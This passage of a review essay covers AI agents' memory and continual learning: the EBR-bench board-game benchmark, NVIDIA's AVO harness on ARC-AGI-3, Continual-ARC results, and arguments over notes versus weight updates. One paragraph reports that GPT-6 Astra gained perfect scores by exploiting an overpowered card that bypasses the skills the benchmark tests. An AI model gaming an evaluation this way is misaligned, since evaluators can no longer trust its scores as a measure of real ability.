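### Practice at a board game

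Agents long failed to improve even when repeating the same task, which should be an easy case for memory. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes EBR-bench, in which an agent repeatedly plays the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, a little-known card game. The agent can take notes, and only its last few games count toward its score. In July, three leading models played up to 30 games each without improving, and all scored far below an experienced human player, who reached 20 of the 21 objectives.

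The transcripts suggest that poor notes were only part of the problem. Before each game, the player builds a deck of cards, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. The models kept choosing similar decks, even in games that didn't count, so they had no results to write down for the decks they never tried. They also played carelessly, losing 2.1 cards per round to "fatigue", the game's form of damage, compared with about 0.6 for the expert and 3.5 for random play. A strategy guide written by the expert added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a later, more detailed guide helped more.

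The July finding no longer holds for the newest models. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now measures learning by comparing a model's score when it gets ten games with its score when it gets only two. At first, the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more objectives with ten games than with two in one setting, and other leading models reached two or three more. The weights stayed the same, so the models must have kept lessons between games through notes and the summaries written during compaction.

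GPT-6 Astra's scores are harder to interpret because it got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, as Epoch AI reported in October. The best human player had found the same trick, but Epoch has since banned the card because it bypasses most of the skills the game was meant to test.

An outside audit of the July version found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes. The auditors suggested making the agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it wants to measure whether a model does this without help. A harness with a routine like dreaming might therefore get better results from the same models. All of these results come from playing a single game repeatedly, so they correspond to the seen test in Continual-ARC and provide little evidence about new tasks.

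### What raised Claude's score on ARC-AGI-3

NVIDIA's AVO system produced a much larger improvement. It plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, in which the score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. NVIDIA (2026) reports that AVO raised Claude Opus 5's score on the 25 public games from a baseline of 30% to 100%. Both figures are for the same model, so the gain came from the program around it.

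AVO's result can't be credited to persistent memory, because AVO combines a memory that lasts throughout the work with tools and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. NVIDIA credits the complete system and doesn't give a score for AVO without its memory.

In the version of Continual-ARC based on ARC-AGI-3, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 25.8% of the levels in a plain loop and 65.8% in the prime-agent harness. It still solved 65.8% when Lenton and colleagues wiped the harness's stored state before every level. The harness helped the model play better within a level, but what it kept from earlier levels did not change the share solved.

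AVO's memory may still have mattered, since each game has several levels and notes on the early ones could help with the later ones. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much depends on what a model retains during a game. On unpublished games at high reasoning effort, Astra scored 54.8% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the harness preserved its reasoning between calls and compacted long conversations. But both harnesses provided continuity within one session, which the first section distinguished from memory that survives into the next.

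### Can outside storage replace learning in the weights?

The belief that memory can help an agent with unfamiliar tasks is older than most of the systems described here. *CLIN* (2023) presented an agent that learned from simulated science tasks, such as growing a plant, while its model stayed frozen. Its memory raised its first-attempt score by 13 points on new tasks and by 4 points on known tasks in new surroundings. *Memento-Skills* later used skills it had written to more than double its accuracy on new academic questions. Stored text can therefore help with unfamiliar tasks if a procedure that worked before works again. ARC puzzles are a hard case because each has its own rule.

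Those who favour outside memory also argue that the failures so far come from managing it badly. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends turning past attempts into general lessons and skills while keeping links to the original records. In the study of faulty memories described earlier, Zhang and colleagues likewise gave the agent separate stores for raw examples and general lessons. Their design follows a neuroscience theory that the brain records events quickly and extracts general knowledge from them slowly.

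*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) accepts the division into fast and slow learning, but places slow learning in the model's weights and treats an agent's notes as raw material for later training. Downes (2026), in *What is agent memory?*, similarly says that in people "the model is the memory", and compares notes to sticky notes and alarm clocks. This contrast describes how people differ from current agents, but it doesn't show that an agent has to work the way people do.

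Continual-ARC supports the second view for new kinds of problem and the first for familiar ones. Lenton and colleagues go further and expect harnesses to become thin programs that continually train the model inside them, instead of accumulating files. One experiment with a strong teacher is a narrow basis for that prediction. Training can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones. The trained Qwen showed no measurable forgetting, but each round of training drew on every earlier game, which takes more compute as an agent's history grows.

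Stored text also has practical advantages that these experiments didn't measure. A developer can move a folder of notes to a newer model, whereas the adapter works only with Qwen3.5-9B. Someone can also open a note and correct it. In the versions with several users, one adapter learned from all of them, and Lenton and colleagues point out that what such a system keeps from one person could reach another. They used abstract puzzles, so no private information was at risk. If the users had been a company's customers, deleting one customer's details from a shared folder would have been difficult, as the broken-leg example showed, but the company could at least have searched the files for the customer's name.
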